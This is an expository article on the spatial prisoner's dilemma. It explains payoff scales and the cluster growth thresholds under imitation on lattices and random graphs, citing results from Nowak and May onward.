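# The spatial prisoner's dilemma with learning agents: how temptation changes cooperation and defector clusters on a lattice

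## The game, the lattice and the meaning of r

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a family of computer models in which agents on a grid play a simple game with their neighbours and revise their behaviour based on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players both do well by cooperating, but each does better by defecting while the other cooperates. The biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known version of the model in 1992, and researchers have since modelled many other kinds of agent, including some that learn from experience. Cooperation can survive in these models even though nothing enforces it. Its survival depends largely on the temptation to defect, which is how much more a player earns by defecting on a cooperator than by cooperating with one. As temptation changes, patches of cooperators may spread, stay stable or vanish.

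Comparing studies takes care because authors measure temptation on different scales and use the same letters for different quantities. In much of this literature, a higher r means a harder dilemma. In work on public goods games, which are closely related to the prisoner's dilemma but involve larger groups, r usually stands for the number that multiplies everyone's contributions, and a higher r makes cooperation easier. Cooperation can therefore fall as r increases in one paper and rise in another without the results conflicting.

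### Four payoffs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that goes with it. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each gets off more lightly by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both fare worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Silence corresponds to cooperating (C) and confession to defecting (D). A player's payoff depends on both choices:

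| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R, the reward | S, the "sucker's" payoff |
| Player defects | T, the temptation payoff | P, the punishment |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player who defects gets T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so two self-interested players defect and receive P each, although they would each have received R by cooperating. Many authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

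The same reasoning carries over to a large population in which everyone meets everyone equally often. Suppose a fraction x of the population cooperates. A cooperator then earns xR + (1 − x)S per meeting on average, and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. The defector's lead is

x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S).

Both differences in brackets are positive, so defectors earn more than cooperators at every value of x. If behaviour that earns more also spreads faster, cooperators die out. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, derives this result from the replicator equation, in which a behaviour grows at a rate set by how far its payoff exceeds the average. With R = 1 and P = 0, the only stable state for any T above 1 and S below 0 contains no cooperators.

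The argument assumes that cooperators and defectors face the same mixture of partners. A lattice removes that assumption.

### The lattice

Each agent occupies one cell of a square lattice and plays only with its neighbours. In each round it takes the same action towards all of them, and its score is the sum of its payoffs. Some authors use the mean instead, which only rescales the scores if every agent has the same number of neighbours.

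Most studies use one of two neighbourhoods. The von Neumann neighbourhood contains the four nearest cells, to the north, east, south and west. The Moore neighbourhood contains all eight surrounding cells. Behaviour spreads equally fast in all directions with the Moore neighbourhood, but takes two steps to reach a diagonal cell with the von Neumann neighbourhood. An agent's next action can also depend on agents it never plays with, because its neighbours' scores depend on their own neighbours. Hauert counts 13 cells that affect each update with the von Neumann neighbourhood and 25 with the Moore neighbourhood.

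Agents on the border of a grid would have fewer partners than the rest, so modellers usually join the top edge to the bottom and the left edge to the right, making the grid a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface). Hauert's simulations used a wrapped grid of 51 by 51 cells. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a wrapped grid of 30 by 30, with four neighbours per agent.

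In some models each agent also plays a game against itself, which adds R to every cooperator's score and P to every defector's. This self-interaction helps cooperators and changes the thresholds at which they spread or decline. Both versions remain in use. *Global Patterns from Local Interactions* deals mainly with play without self-interaction but includes some results with it.

The timing of updates also varies. Under simultaneous (synchronous) updating, all agents play and then revise their actions at once, which makes up one generation. Under one-at-a-time (asynchronous) updating, the program picks an agent at random, calculates the scores it needs, and lets it revise its action before picking another. A generation is then as many updates as there are cells, so each agent gets one turn on average.

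A cluster is a connected group of cells whose occupants all take the same action. Cooperators inside a cooperative cluster play mostly with each other and repeatedly collect R, while defectors exploit those on the edge. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) explains the survival of cooperation on lattices by this balance between gains in the interior and losses at the boundary.

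### Copying a neighbour and learning from one's own payoffs

An agent can revise its action in two quite different ways.

An agent can learn by copying the action of a neighbour that scored well. Nowak and May used the simplest such rule, unconditional imitation, in which every agent adopts the action of the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself. Other rules add chance. Under the Fermi rule, an agent compares its score with that of a randomly chosen neighbour. The further the neighbour is ahead, the more likely the agent is to copy it, but the agent sometimes copies a neighbour that scored lower.

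An agent can instead learn from its own payoffs. It tries an action, and the payoff makes it more or less likely to repeat that action. In the simplest version, the agent has an aspiration level, which is the payoff it counts as good enough. It keeps its action after a payoff above that level and switches after one below. In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation it can recognise. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes copying as looking outward and reinforcement learning as introspective. A reinforcement learner may observe what its neighbours do, but it doesn't need to know their payoffs.

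Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that imitation cannot introduce a behaviour that nobody in the population currently shows. Once every agent defects, agents that only copy will defect forever. An agent whose neighbours all act as it does also has nothing different to copy, so under pure copying, behaviour changes only where cooperators and defectors touch. An agent that learns from its own payoffs can switch even in the middle of a solid block, so new clusters can start far from existing ones and old clusters can break up from the inside.

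Nowak and May's agents learn only in the loose sense that they copy successful neighbours. They remember only their current action from one round to the next, and they do not improve with experience. Doebeli and Hauert note that the spread of successful behaviour to nearby cells can represent imitation or reproduction, in which a successful neighbour's offspring takes over the cell. The reproduction interpretation fits an animal that inherits its behaviour and never changes it.

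The evidence on people does not fully favour either kind of rule. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which imitation explained about 62% of strategic choices and left up to 38% unexplained. They also cite experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than what they earned.

### The payoff scales

Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of scores, so modellers usually set R = 1 and P = 0 and vary the others. Multiplying does matter under a noisy rule such as the Fermi rule, because it changes the size of payoff differences relative to the noise. Most lattice studies use one of the following scales.

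| Scale | T | R | P | S | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak game, b | b | 1 | 0 | 0 | Harder to cooperate |
| Dilemma strength, r | 1 + r | 1 | 0 | −r | Harder to cooperate |
| Separate strengths, Dg and Dr | 1 + Dg | 1 | 0 | −Dr | Harder to cooperate, for either one |
| Synergy factor, often also r | Group game: r multiplies the common pool | | | | Easier to cooperate |

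Nowak and May's weak game has one parameter, b, which normally lies between 1 and 2; above 2, a pair could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The game is "weak" because P and S are equal, so a player facing a defector earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. Martin Nowak's textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* replaces P = 0 with a very small positive number ε, which restores the strict ranking while barely changing any score.

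The dilemma strength r comes from a different starting point. Cooperating here means paying a cost c to give the other player a benefit B, written as a capital to keep it apart from the weak game's b. Two cooperators each end up with R = B − c. A defector who meets a cooperator gets T = B, the cooperator gets S = −c, and two defectors get P = 0. Dividing everything by B − c makes R equal to 1. T becomes B/(B − c), which is the same as 1 + c/(B − c), and S becomes −c/(B − c). So

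r = c/(B − c), with T = 1 + r and S = −r.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the raw payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Halving them gives 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, so r is 0.5. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) instead gives r as c/b, where c is the cost and b the benefit. That would make r one third here, but it does not produce the payoffs T = 1 + r and S = −r. Doebeli and Hauert's review uses the correct ratio, cost over net benefit, or c/(b − c). With this ratio, r = 1 means that the benefit is twice the cost.

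The dilemma has two separate strengths. Dg = T − R is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and Dr = P − S is what a player saves by defecting against a defector. *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games* (Wang, Kokubo and colleagues, 2015) proposes dividing both by R − P so that games with different raw payoffs can be compared. A game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 has scaled strengths of 1 and 0.5. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2018) sorts games by the signs of the two strengths. If both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If Dg is positive and Dr is negative, it is the snowdrift game, also called chicken, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

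No formula converts b into r, because the two scales set Dg and Dr differently. On the r scale, both strengths equal r. Weng and Lee, for example, set Dg = Dr and vary them together. In the weak game, Dg is b − 1 and Dr is always zero, which puts the game exactly on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. The two scales therefore match only at b = 1 and r = 0, where defecting gains nothing and there is no dilemma. Treating b = 1.5 as r = 0.5 matches T but leaves out the loss that a cooperator suffers from each defecting neighbour. This loss may matter a lot, since Weng and Lee cite earlier findings that cooperation responds more strongly to Dr than to Dg.

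The synergy factor r belongs to the public goods game, in which each of n players may put one unit into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by r and shared equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed unit returns r/n to its contributor, so a player does better by keeping it when r is below n. But when r is above 1, the group does best if everyone contributes.

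Doebeli and Hauert's conversion between the two meanings of r shows that dilemma strength falls as the synergy factor rises. A public goods game in a group of n is equivalent to n − 1 two-player dilemmas, with a benefit of r/n per partner and a cost of (n − r)/[n(n − 1)]. Putting these into c/(B − c) gives a dilemma strength of (n − r)/[n(r − 1)], where r is still the synergy factor. In a group of six, a synergy factor of 2 corresponds to a dilemma strength of about 0.67, a factor of 3 to 0.25, and a factor of 4 to about 0.11.

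Papers also differ in what they mean by b and r. Zheng and colleagues write T = 1 + b and S = −b, so their b is the dilemma strength r, not the b of the weak game. For the snowdrift game, Hauert uses r as a scale, with T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r.

### Which way temptation pushes

In the standard copying models, cooperation falls as temptation rises. In the simulations on Hauert's EvoLudo website, cooperators persist in compact clusters when the dilemma strength r is small and die out when r is larger.

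The smallest square cluster, a two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, shows why. With von Neumann neighbourhoods and no self-interaction, each cooperator has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours and scores 2 − 2r. Each defector beside the block has one cooperating neighbour and scores 1 + r. Under unconditional imitation with simultaneous updating, the block grows if the cooperators score more, which requires r < 1/3. Above that value, all four cooperators copy a defector and the block disappears in one step. Hauert's general growth condition for such blocks, T < 2 + 2S, gives the same threshold.

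In the weak game, the cooperators score 2 and the defectors beside them score b, so the block grows for every b below 2. At T = 1.5, the same four cooperators therefore spread in the weak game and vanish on the other payoff scale. The threshold also depends on the neighbourhood. With Moore neighbourhoods, each cooperator in the weak game scores 3, and the best-placed defectors touch two cooperators and score 2b, which lowers the threshold to b = 1.5. Self-interaction raises each cooperator's score to 4 and the threshold back to 2.

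Larger clusters behave less predictably when copying is noisier. EvoLudo simulates one such cluster, a broad, straight stripe of cooperators, with r close to the value at which cooperators die out. Defectors cannot break through the straight edge, and the cooperators advance. But their uneven advance makes the edge ragged, and defectors push into the gaps. Small clusters of cooperators break away and drift among the defectors. Growing clusters often split in two, and shrinking ones tend to disappear because a smaller cluster protects its members less.

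## Copying the best neighbour: when clusters grow, hold or shrink

Nowak and May introduced their model in *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (Nature, 1992) and developed it in *The spatial dilemmas of evolution* (1993). The only randomness is in the starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors. The rules determine every later step, so comparing the scores at a cluster's edge by hand shows whether it will grow.

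### The 1992 model

In the model May describes in *Necessity and Chance*, each agent plays the weak game with its eight Moore neighbours and once with itself in every generation. All agents then update simultaneously by unconditional imitation. May suggests that playing against oneself is reasonable if each cell stands for an organised group that holds a territory rather than an individual.

In the weak game (R = 1, T = b, P = S = 0), a cooperator scores one point for each cooperator in the three-by-three square centred on its cell, including itself, so its score is a whole number from 1 to 9. A defector scores b for each cooperating neighbour, so its score ranges from 0 to 8b.

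Unconditional imitation uses only the ranking of these scores, not the size of the gaps. The ranking can change only when b passes a value at which a cooperator and a defector can tie. These values are ratios of whole numbers, and Szabó and Fáth call them break points. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) lists the thirteen between 1 and 2: 9/8, 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 9/7, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3, 7/4 and 9/5. Changing b between two adjacent break points has no effect, so cooperation changes in steps as temptation rises. For example, a lattice at b = 1.81 and one at b = 1.99 go through identical histories if they start out the same.

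The outcome exactly at a break point can depend on how the program settles ties. In the textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the model picks at random among the top scorers. In other programs, an agent keeps its action unless a neighbour scored strictly higher.

### Counting payoffs at the edge of a cluster

A single defector on a lattice full of cooperators exploits all eight neighbours and scores 8b. Each of those neighbours gets nothing from the defector and scores 8, while the cooperators one step further out touch no defector and score 9. The neighbours copy whoever scores highest around them, so the defector spreads only if 8b is more than 9, or b is above 1.125. Below that value the defector survives but doesn't spread, because none of its neighbours scores more than 8.

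When b is above 9/8, the defector converts all eight neighbours and has no cooperators left to exploit. In the three-by-three block, the middle cell scores 0, the four side cells score 3b and the four corner cells score 5b. A corner defector borders a cooperator scoring 8 diagonally outside it, and a side defector borders cooperators scoring 7. If b is below 1.4, 5b is less than 7, so the outer eight cells all switch back and leave the single defector to start again. If b is between 1.4 and 1.6, only the corners switch back at first. The block becomes a five-cell cross and then a single defector, so the cycle takes three generations instead of two.

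A two-by-two block of defectors has no middle cell. Each of its members touches three defectors and five cooperators and scores 5b, and each sees one cooperator that scores 8. The cooperators around the block can in turn see others, further away, that score 9. Three outcomes follow:

- Below b = 1.6, 5b is less than 8, and the whole block vanishes in one step.
- Between 1.6 and 1.8, 5b lies between 8 and 9. The defectors keep their action and the cooperators keep theirs, so the block stands still.
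- Above 1.8, 5b is more than 9, and the block grows to four by four.

The long straight sides of a larger block are weaker than its corners. A defector on a straight side touches only three cooperators and scores 3b. The cooperators facing it each touch three defectors and score 6, so the side retreats when b is below 2. A large block of defectors therefore shrinks when b is below 1.8, because its sides retreat and its corners can't advance. Between 1.8 and 2, the sides still retreat but the corners advance.

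A single cooperator among defectors scores 1, from the game with itself, and disappears at once because the defectors around it score b. With self-interaction, a two-by-two block of cooperators grows for any b below 2. Once the block has straight sides, they advance under the same condition, because a cooperator on the edge scores 6 and a defector facing it scores 3b.

Cooperators thus advance along every straight front when b is below 2, yet defectors survive at moderate temptation because those in small or thin clusters touch more cooperators, on average, than those in large ones. A lone defector touches eight cooperators, a defector in a line one cell thick touches six, and one on the side of a large block touches three. The cooperators beside a thin line score 6, which is less than the line's 6b at any b above 1, so the defectors in the line don't switch to cooperation. Below b = 1.5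 the line doesn't grow either, because the cooperators beside it copy those behind them, which score 9. Above 1.5 the line grows to a thickness of three, but the defectors on its new sides score only 3b, and it shrinks back. Large defector clusters therefore shrink to small or thin remnants that cooperators cannot eliminate.

In *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017) simulated the model with self-interaction on wrapped grids of up to 1,000 by 1,000 cells, discarding the first 1,000 generations. Below b = 1.8, cooperators formed a nearly static web across the whole grid and made up roughly 70 to 90% of agents. Just above 1.8, their share dropped to about 30%. On grids of 100 by 100 cells, the most common defector clusters at b = 1.79 had about ten members, and clusters of more than 100 hardly ever occurred. At b = 1.81, the distribution of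 cluster sizes had a long tail of large clusters. Cluster frequency in the tail fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 56 extra cells, compared with about every eight cells at b = 1.79.

### Both kinds expand between 1.8 and 2

When b lies between 1.8 and 2, defectors advance at corners and cooperators advance along straight edges. Neither side can eliminate the other, because each advance creates the shape that favours the opponent. A growing block of cooperators runs into others and becomes dented and jagged, which leaves places where defectors touch five or more cooperators and outscore everybody. A growing block of defectors develops straight sides, where cooperators push it back. Clusters of both kinds keep expanding, colliding and breaking up.

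The share of cooperators barely changes while this goes on. May reports that it fluctuates around 0.318 for almost all starting proportions and arrangements. One of his examples began with 60% cooperators on a 400-by-400 grid and ran for 300 generations. Kolotev and colleagues measured an average that agrees with this value when temptation was above 1.8, although individual runs on small grids varied widely around it.

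The number 0.318 comes from a special case in which the starting pattern is symmetrical. A single defector starts in the centre of a field of cooperators, again with b between 1.8 and 2. It grows into a three-by-three block and then a five-by-five block. In the third generation the corners advance again, but the middle of each side is now too far from a corner to benefit from it, and a notch of cooperators two cells deep opens there. The rules are the same in all four directions, so the pattern keeps its initial symmetry as its interior grows more intricate. May compared the results to lace doilies, rose windows and Persian carpets. He and Nowak called them dynamic fractals because similar structures recur at larger and larger scales.

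After t generations the pattern is 2t + 1 cells wide. Whenever t is a power of 2, its outline closes into a full square and the share of cooperators inside it reaches a minimum. From there the corners expand and the sides erode until the next square forms at generation 2t. May estimates the share in between as follows. At i generations after t, the pattern is 2t + 1 + 2i cells wide and contains roughly 4(2i)(2t + 1 − 2i) cooperators. Write s for i/t, the fraction of the way to the next square. For large t the share of cooperators is then

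4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)².

This rises from 0 to one half at s = 1/3 and returns to 0 at s = 1. Its average over the whole interval is

4 ∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318.

May calls the calculation crude, but it fits the symmetrical pattern better than he and Nowak expected. It also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts, even though they lack the geometry the formula is based on. May writes that he and Nowak do not know why, and Kolotev and colleagues confirm the match without explaining it. The value 0.318 is therefore well replicated but has been derived only for the symmetrical pattern.

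The symmetrical patterns have little biological meaning, as May says, because any irregularity in the starting arrangement, the timing or the copying destroys them. A finite lattice must eventually freeze or repeat itself, because the rules are deterministic and the number of possible arrangements is finite. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, adds that this may take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

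### Removing self-interaction

If agents no longer play against themselves, every cooperator loses one point and every defector's score stays the same. All the thresholds fall:

| Event | With self-interaction | Without self-interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A lone defector spreads | 8b > 9: b above 1.125 | 8b > 8: b above 1 |
| A 2×2 block of defectors survives | 5b > 8: b above 1.6 | 5b > 7: b above 1.4 |
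| The corners of a defector block advance | 5b > 9: b above 1.8 | 5b > 8: b above 1.6 |
| A 2×2 block of cooperators grows | 2b < 4: b below 2 | 2b < 3: b below 1.5 |
| Cooperators advance along a straight edge | 3b < 6: b below 2 | 3b < 5: b below 1.667 |
| An isolated 3×3 block of cooperators survives | 3b < 9: b below 3 | 3b < 8: b below 2.667 |

Without self-interaction, cooperator and defector clusters both grow when temptation is between 1.6 and 5/3, a much narrower range than the 1.8 to 2 found with it. When comparing papers, a threshold of 1.8 with self-interaction therefore corresponds to 1.6 without it, and the straight-edge threshold of 2 corresponds to 5/3.

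Nowak describes how the lattice changes as b rises, using a wrapped grid of 100 by 100 cells without self-interaction. At b = 1.10 most agents cooperate, and the defectors form motionless lines, along with a few single cells that grow to nine cells and shrink back. At 1.15 the ends of the lines flicker, because a defector there touches seven cooperators and scores 7b, which now just exceeds 8, the most a cooperator can score. At 1.35 the lines have joined into a network that alternates between one and three cells thick, because a defector within a line touches six cooperators and 6b now also exceeds 8. At 1.55 the network is irregular and static, and cooperators are still in the majority.

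By the time temptation reaches 1.65, the corners of defector blocks can advance too. The pattern keeps changing, but the share of cooperators stays close to 0.30 from most starting points. This range also produces "walkers", groups of ten cooperators that move through a field of defectors. A single walker has little effect, but a collision between two can make cooperation spread rapidly. At 1.70 the lattice is almost static again, with a few clusters of cooperators left among defectors.

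Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, measured this decline on a much larger scale. He used a wrapped grid of 100 by 100 cells, the weak game and unconditional imitation, and started each run with every agent equally likely to cooperate or defect. For each value of T (the b of the weak game), he ran 1,000 simulations of about 100 steps and recorded the final state. His agents do not play against themselves, so his thresholds belong in the right-hand column of the table above, although he presents the settings as exactly those of Nowak and May. He repeated the experiment on a random graph, in which each agent has eight partners drawn at random from the whole population.

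| T | Cooperation level, lattice | Cooperation level, random graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| 1.15 | 0.882 | 0.635 |
| 1.30 | 0.903 | 0.434 |
| 1.45 | 0.880 | 0.190 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 1.70 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |

On the lattice, cooperation stays near 90% until T = 1.55, then falls to 43% at 1.60, 21% at 1.65 and about 0.02% at 1.67. It falls in steps at break points in T. The results for 1.65 and 1.66 are identical to the last digit, as are those for 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70, because no break point lies within either group. The value 1.60 is itself a break point, where a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores exactly 8 and ties with a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. The 43% level therefore applies only at T = 1.60 and depends on the rule for ties.

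Cooperation sometimes rises as temptation increases. It goes from 0.82 at T = 1.40 to 0.90 at T = 1.50. Both of these values are break points, but cooperation also rises slightly between values that are not, from 0.882 at T = 1.15 to 0.903 at T = 1.30. More temptation can change the shape of the defectors' network and leave it thinner. Despite these small reversals, cooperation stays high overall up to T = 1.55 and then collapses.

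The figure of 0.21 probably understates the long-run level. Nowak reports about 0.30 for the same range of b, and Segovia-Martin's runs at 1.65 had a standard deviation of 0.14, far more than expected if every lattice had settled into the same steady fluctuation. Segovia-Martin describes these lattices as full of clusters that were still growing when the simulation stopped.

### The 5/3 threshold and what survives above it

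The payoffs around a three-by-three block of cooperators explain why the collapse ends at T = 5/3. Without self-interaction, the cooperator in the centre scores 8, those in the middle of each side score 5 and those at the corners score 3. The highest-scoring defectors are opposite the middle of each side, where they touch three cooperators and score 3T. If 3T is less than 5, they copy the cooperators in front of them and the block grows. Above T = 5/3, they keep defecting and the block stops growing.

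The block still survives while T is below 8/3, because each of its eight outer cells touches the centre, whose score of 8 is higher than 3T. A two-by-two block has no such centre and dies when T is above 1.5. A strip two cells wide also lacks one, and its members score at most 5. Any rectangle at least three cells wide in both directions is safe below 8/3, because every cell in it either has eight cooperating neighbours or touches a cell that does.

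These rectangles account for all the stable cooperation that Segovia-Martin found above 5/3. At T = 1.70, an average of 0.226 clusters survived per lattice, about one for every four or five runs. Of these, 76.5% were three-by-three blocks and 18.6% were three by four. The cooperation level of 0.0002 therefore comes from a few lattices with one small block each and a large majority with no cooperators.

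Such blocks are rare because they must form in the first few steps, while other cooperators are still scattered around them. A defector next to a block may also touch some of these cooperators, which raises its score. With five cooperating neighbours it scores 5T, more than the 8 scored by the cooperator at the centre of the block, and defection can spread into the block. The number of survivors falls again between T = 1.70 and T = 1.80, to 0.05 per lattice. The only break point between those values is 7/4, above which a defector with four cooperating neighbours outscores a cooperator with seven.

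The level of cooperation when T is above 5/3 also depends on the starting mixture. Nowak points out that the final share of cooperators varies strongly with the initial arrangement unless T is between 1.6 and 5/3. Segovia-Martin tried only an even split of cooperators and defectors. A lattice that began with more cooperators would contain more blocks of them at the start, so the level of 0.0002 at T = 1.70 does not apply to every starting mixture.

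Segovia-Martin argues that the collapse is "kinetic rather than critical", meaning that large rectangles can still grow but the supply of other growing shapes runs out. That fits the first part of the fall. When T is between 1.6 and 5/3, a rectangle still expands along its sides, while irregular clusters lose cells because defectors in their dents can now outscore even a fully protected cooperator. The argument fits the last part less well, because the drop from 0.21 to 0.0002 happens exactly where rectangles lose their ability to grow. He also treats 5 − 3T as the speed at which a block's edge advances, and attributes some of the slowdown to that speed falling as T approaches 5/3. But under unconditional imitation, an edge that can advance moves one cell per step, however small its payoff advantage.

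### The same rule on a random graph

On the random graph, cooperation starts to fall at a much lower temptation, between T = 1.10 and T = 1.15. At T = 1.45 it is 19%, compared with 88% on the lattice. Each agent has eight partners in both cases, so the difference must come from how the partners connect to one another. An agent's neighbours on a lattice are often neighbours of each other, which lets cooperators form compact blocks with straight edges. Two partners of the same agent rarely interact on a large random graph, so no such blocks form.

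Durán and Mulet, in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, had already worked out where the drops should come. They compared a cooperator that has s cooperating partners with a defector that has one fewer. The cooperator wins if s is greater than T(s − 1). When each agent has eight partners, the cooperator wins for every possible s if T is below 8/7, or about 1.14, and cooperation spreads easily. As T rises, the cooperators with the most cooperating partners are the first to lose. Above T = 4/3, a cooperator with four cooperating partners loses to a defector with three. Above 3/2, even a cooperator with three loses to a defector with two, and cooperation can hardly spread. Segovia-Martin's results fit this account. His cooperation level on the random graph falls from 0.917 to 0.635 as T passes 8/7, from 0.434 to 0.207 as T passes 4/3, and from 0.190 to 0.003 as T passes 3/2,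 between 1.45 and 1.55.

Cooperation survives on the random graph as a star, made up of one cooperator and its eight partners, all cooperating. The hub scores 8. Each outer member scores only 1, because the hub is its only cooperating partner, but it keeps cooperating because it copies the higher-scoring hub. A defector next to the star usually touches only one outer member and scores T, so an isolated star would last until T reached 8. Another common surviving cluster has two connected hubs and fourteen outer members.

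Random graphs support less cooperation than the lattice at moderate temptation but slightly more at high temptation. At T = 1.80 their cooperation level is only about 0.004, but that is about 80 times the lattice's level. In both cases the surviving cooperators include at least one whose partners all cooperate, and its high score keeps the agents around it cooperating.

### Four neighbours and general payoffs

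All the thresholds so far assume the weak game, in which a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, carried out the same kind of count for any payoffs, with von Neumann neighbourhoods, no self-interaction and simultaneous unconditional imitation. With only four neighbours there are few cases to compare. Write C₃ for the total score of a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours, D₂ for that of a defector with two, and so on. Then C₃ = 3R + S and D₂ = 2T + 2P, for example. The order of these scores determines which of five regimes applies:

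| Regime | Condition | Outcome from a random start | Range in the weak game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C₂ > D₁, C₃ > D₂ and C₄ > D₃ | Cooperators are the majority, in large, nearly static domains | 1 < b < 4/3 |
| B | C₂ > D₁ and C₃ > D₂, but D₃ > C₄ | Cooperators are a minority, in clusters that keep growing and splitting | 4/3 < b < 3/2 |
| C | D₂ > C₃ > D₁ and D₃ > C₄ > D₂ | Cooperators are a minority, in small, static clusters | 3/2 < b < 2 |
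| D | Any other case with C₄ > D₁ | Defectors take over, though a straight border between two domains would hold | Does not occur |
| E | D₁ > C₄ | Defectors take over from any start | Does not occur |

In regime A, a cooperator always outscores a defector that has one fewer cooperating neighbour, so domains of cooperators expand until only thin lines of defectors separate them. Regime B begins when a defector with three cooperating neighbours outscores a cooperator surrounded entirely by cooperators. It corresponds to the constant change seen at temptation values between 1.8 and 2 in the original model. In regime E, a defector with just one cooperating neighbour outscores every cooperator, so clustering on the lattice does not protect cooperators.

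Schweitzer and colleagues tested the regimes on a grid of 40 by 40 cells with R = 3 and S = 0. In regime A, with T = 3.5 and P = 0.5, cooperators ended up in the majority whether they began with 50, 75 or 90% of the cells. In regime C, with T = 4.5 and P = 1, a single block of nine cooperators grew to thirteen and then stopped. The payoffs in most textbooks, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, lie on the border between regimes C and D, and with them cooperators die out from a random start even on the grid.

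Regime C covers two different kinds of behaviour. In the example that stopped at thirteen cells, the corner cooperators of the block scored less than the defectors beside them (6 against 7.5), so the block could add only one cell in the middle of each side. In the weak game, the corner cooperators score 2 and the defectors beside them score b, so the cooperators win whenever b is below 2. Clusters can then keep extending horizontally and vertically, in a pattern Nowak compares to a railway network. The label "small clusters" therefore suits the weak game less well than games in which P is well above S.

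By the same inequalities, the choice of payoff scale matters a great deal. On the scale T = 1 + r, S = −r, a cooperator with k more cooperating neighbours than a defector has a lead of k − r(4 − k). It earns more than the defector with one extra cooperating neighbour when r is below 1/3, with two when r is below 1, and with three when r is below 3. These thresholds separate regimes A, C, D and E, in that order, and regime B never occurs. At T = 1.4, the weak game produces constant turmoil, whereas this scale produces small, frozen clusters. At T = 2.1 on this scale, cooperators die out from a random start.

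The arrangement of partners matters here too. Durán and Mulet found jumps at 4/3 and 3/2 on random graphs in which each agent has four partners, as on the square lattice, but they found no turmoil between them. They could not derive this result, but suspected that it has to do with the graphs' lack of spatial structure.

Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, examines where the four-neighbour model is chaotic, meaning that a small change at the start leads to a completely different future. He ran two copies of a 50-by-50 lattice that differed in only a few cells and measured how the difference spread. The borders of the chaotic regions are nearly straight lines in the plane of payoffs. They match the lines on which a cooperator and a defector at the edge of some simple shape, such as a stripe or a compact block, earn the same, so the thresholds for growing clusters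 are also the borders of chaos. For random mixtures, this match relies on an approximation that treats the lattice as a patchwork of simple shapes. The mathematical link is exact only when all agents start with the same action.

Aydogmus also finds that, with the same payoffs and rules, chaos depends on the starting share of cooperators. He tried 20, 50 and 80%, and one band of chaotic behaviour appeared only at 50%. In another region, a very small disturbance dies out, but a larger one keeps the lattice in permanent turmoil.

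## Noise, timing and other copying rules

Nowak and May's agents all update at the same time, never make mistakes and always copy the highest scorer nearby. Other researchers soon relaxed each of these assumptions. The early dispute was mainly about temptation values between 1.8 and 2, where cooperators and defectors both expand.

### Updating one agent at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that societies have no global clock to make everyone act together. They reran the experiment in which a single defector grows into a symmetrical pattern, using a 99-by-99 grid with fixed edges. They give no value of b, but this pattern forms only when b is between 1.8 and 2. With simultaneous updating, the pattern still appeared. When only one agent could update at a time, the whole grid was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same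 thing happened from every start that included at least one defector.

Scores along a straight edge help explain the difference. Under simultaneous updating, the whole front row of defectors facing a block of cooperators switches to cooperation together, so the edge stays straight. When agents update one at a time, one defector switches first and sticks out from the edge. The defector next to it now touches four cooperators instead of three and scores 4b, which is at least 7.2. Its highest-scoring cooperating neighbour scores only 7, so it keeps defecting, and the agent that switched soon copies it and defects again. Cooperators therefore stop advancing along straight edges, while the corners of defector clusters still advance. Below b = 1.75, 4b is less than 7, and the neighbouring defector switches too.

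Huberman and Glance also tried updating agents singly but with out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators and defectors still coexist when agents interact in continuous time, when cells are scattered at random in two or three dimensions, and when copying depends partly on chance. The two sides were largely describing results for different values of the temptation b, and cooperation is far more robust when b is lower.

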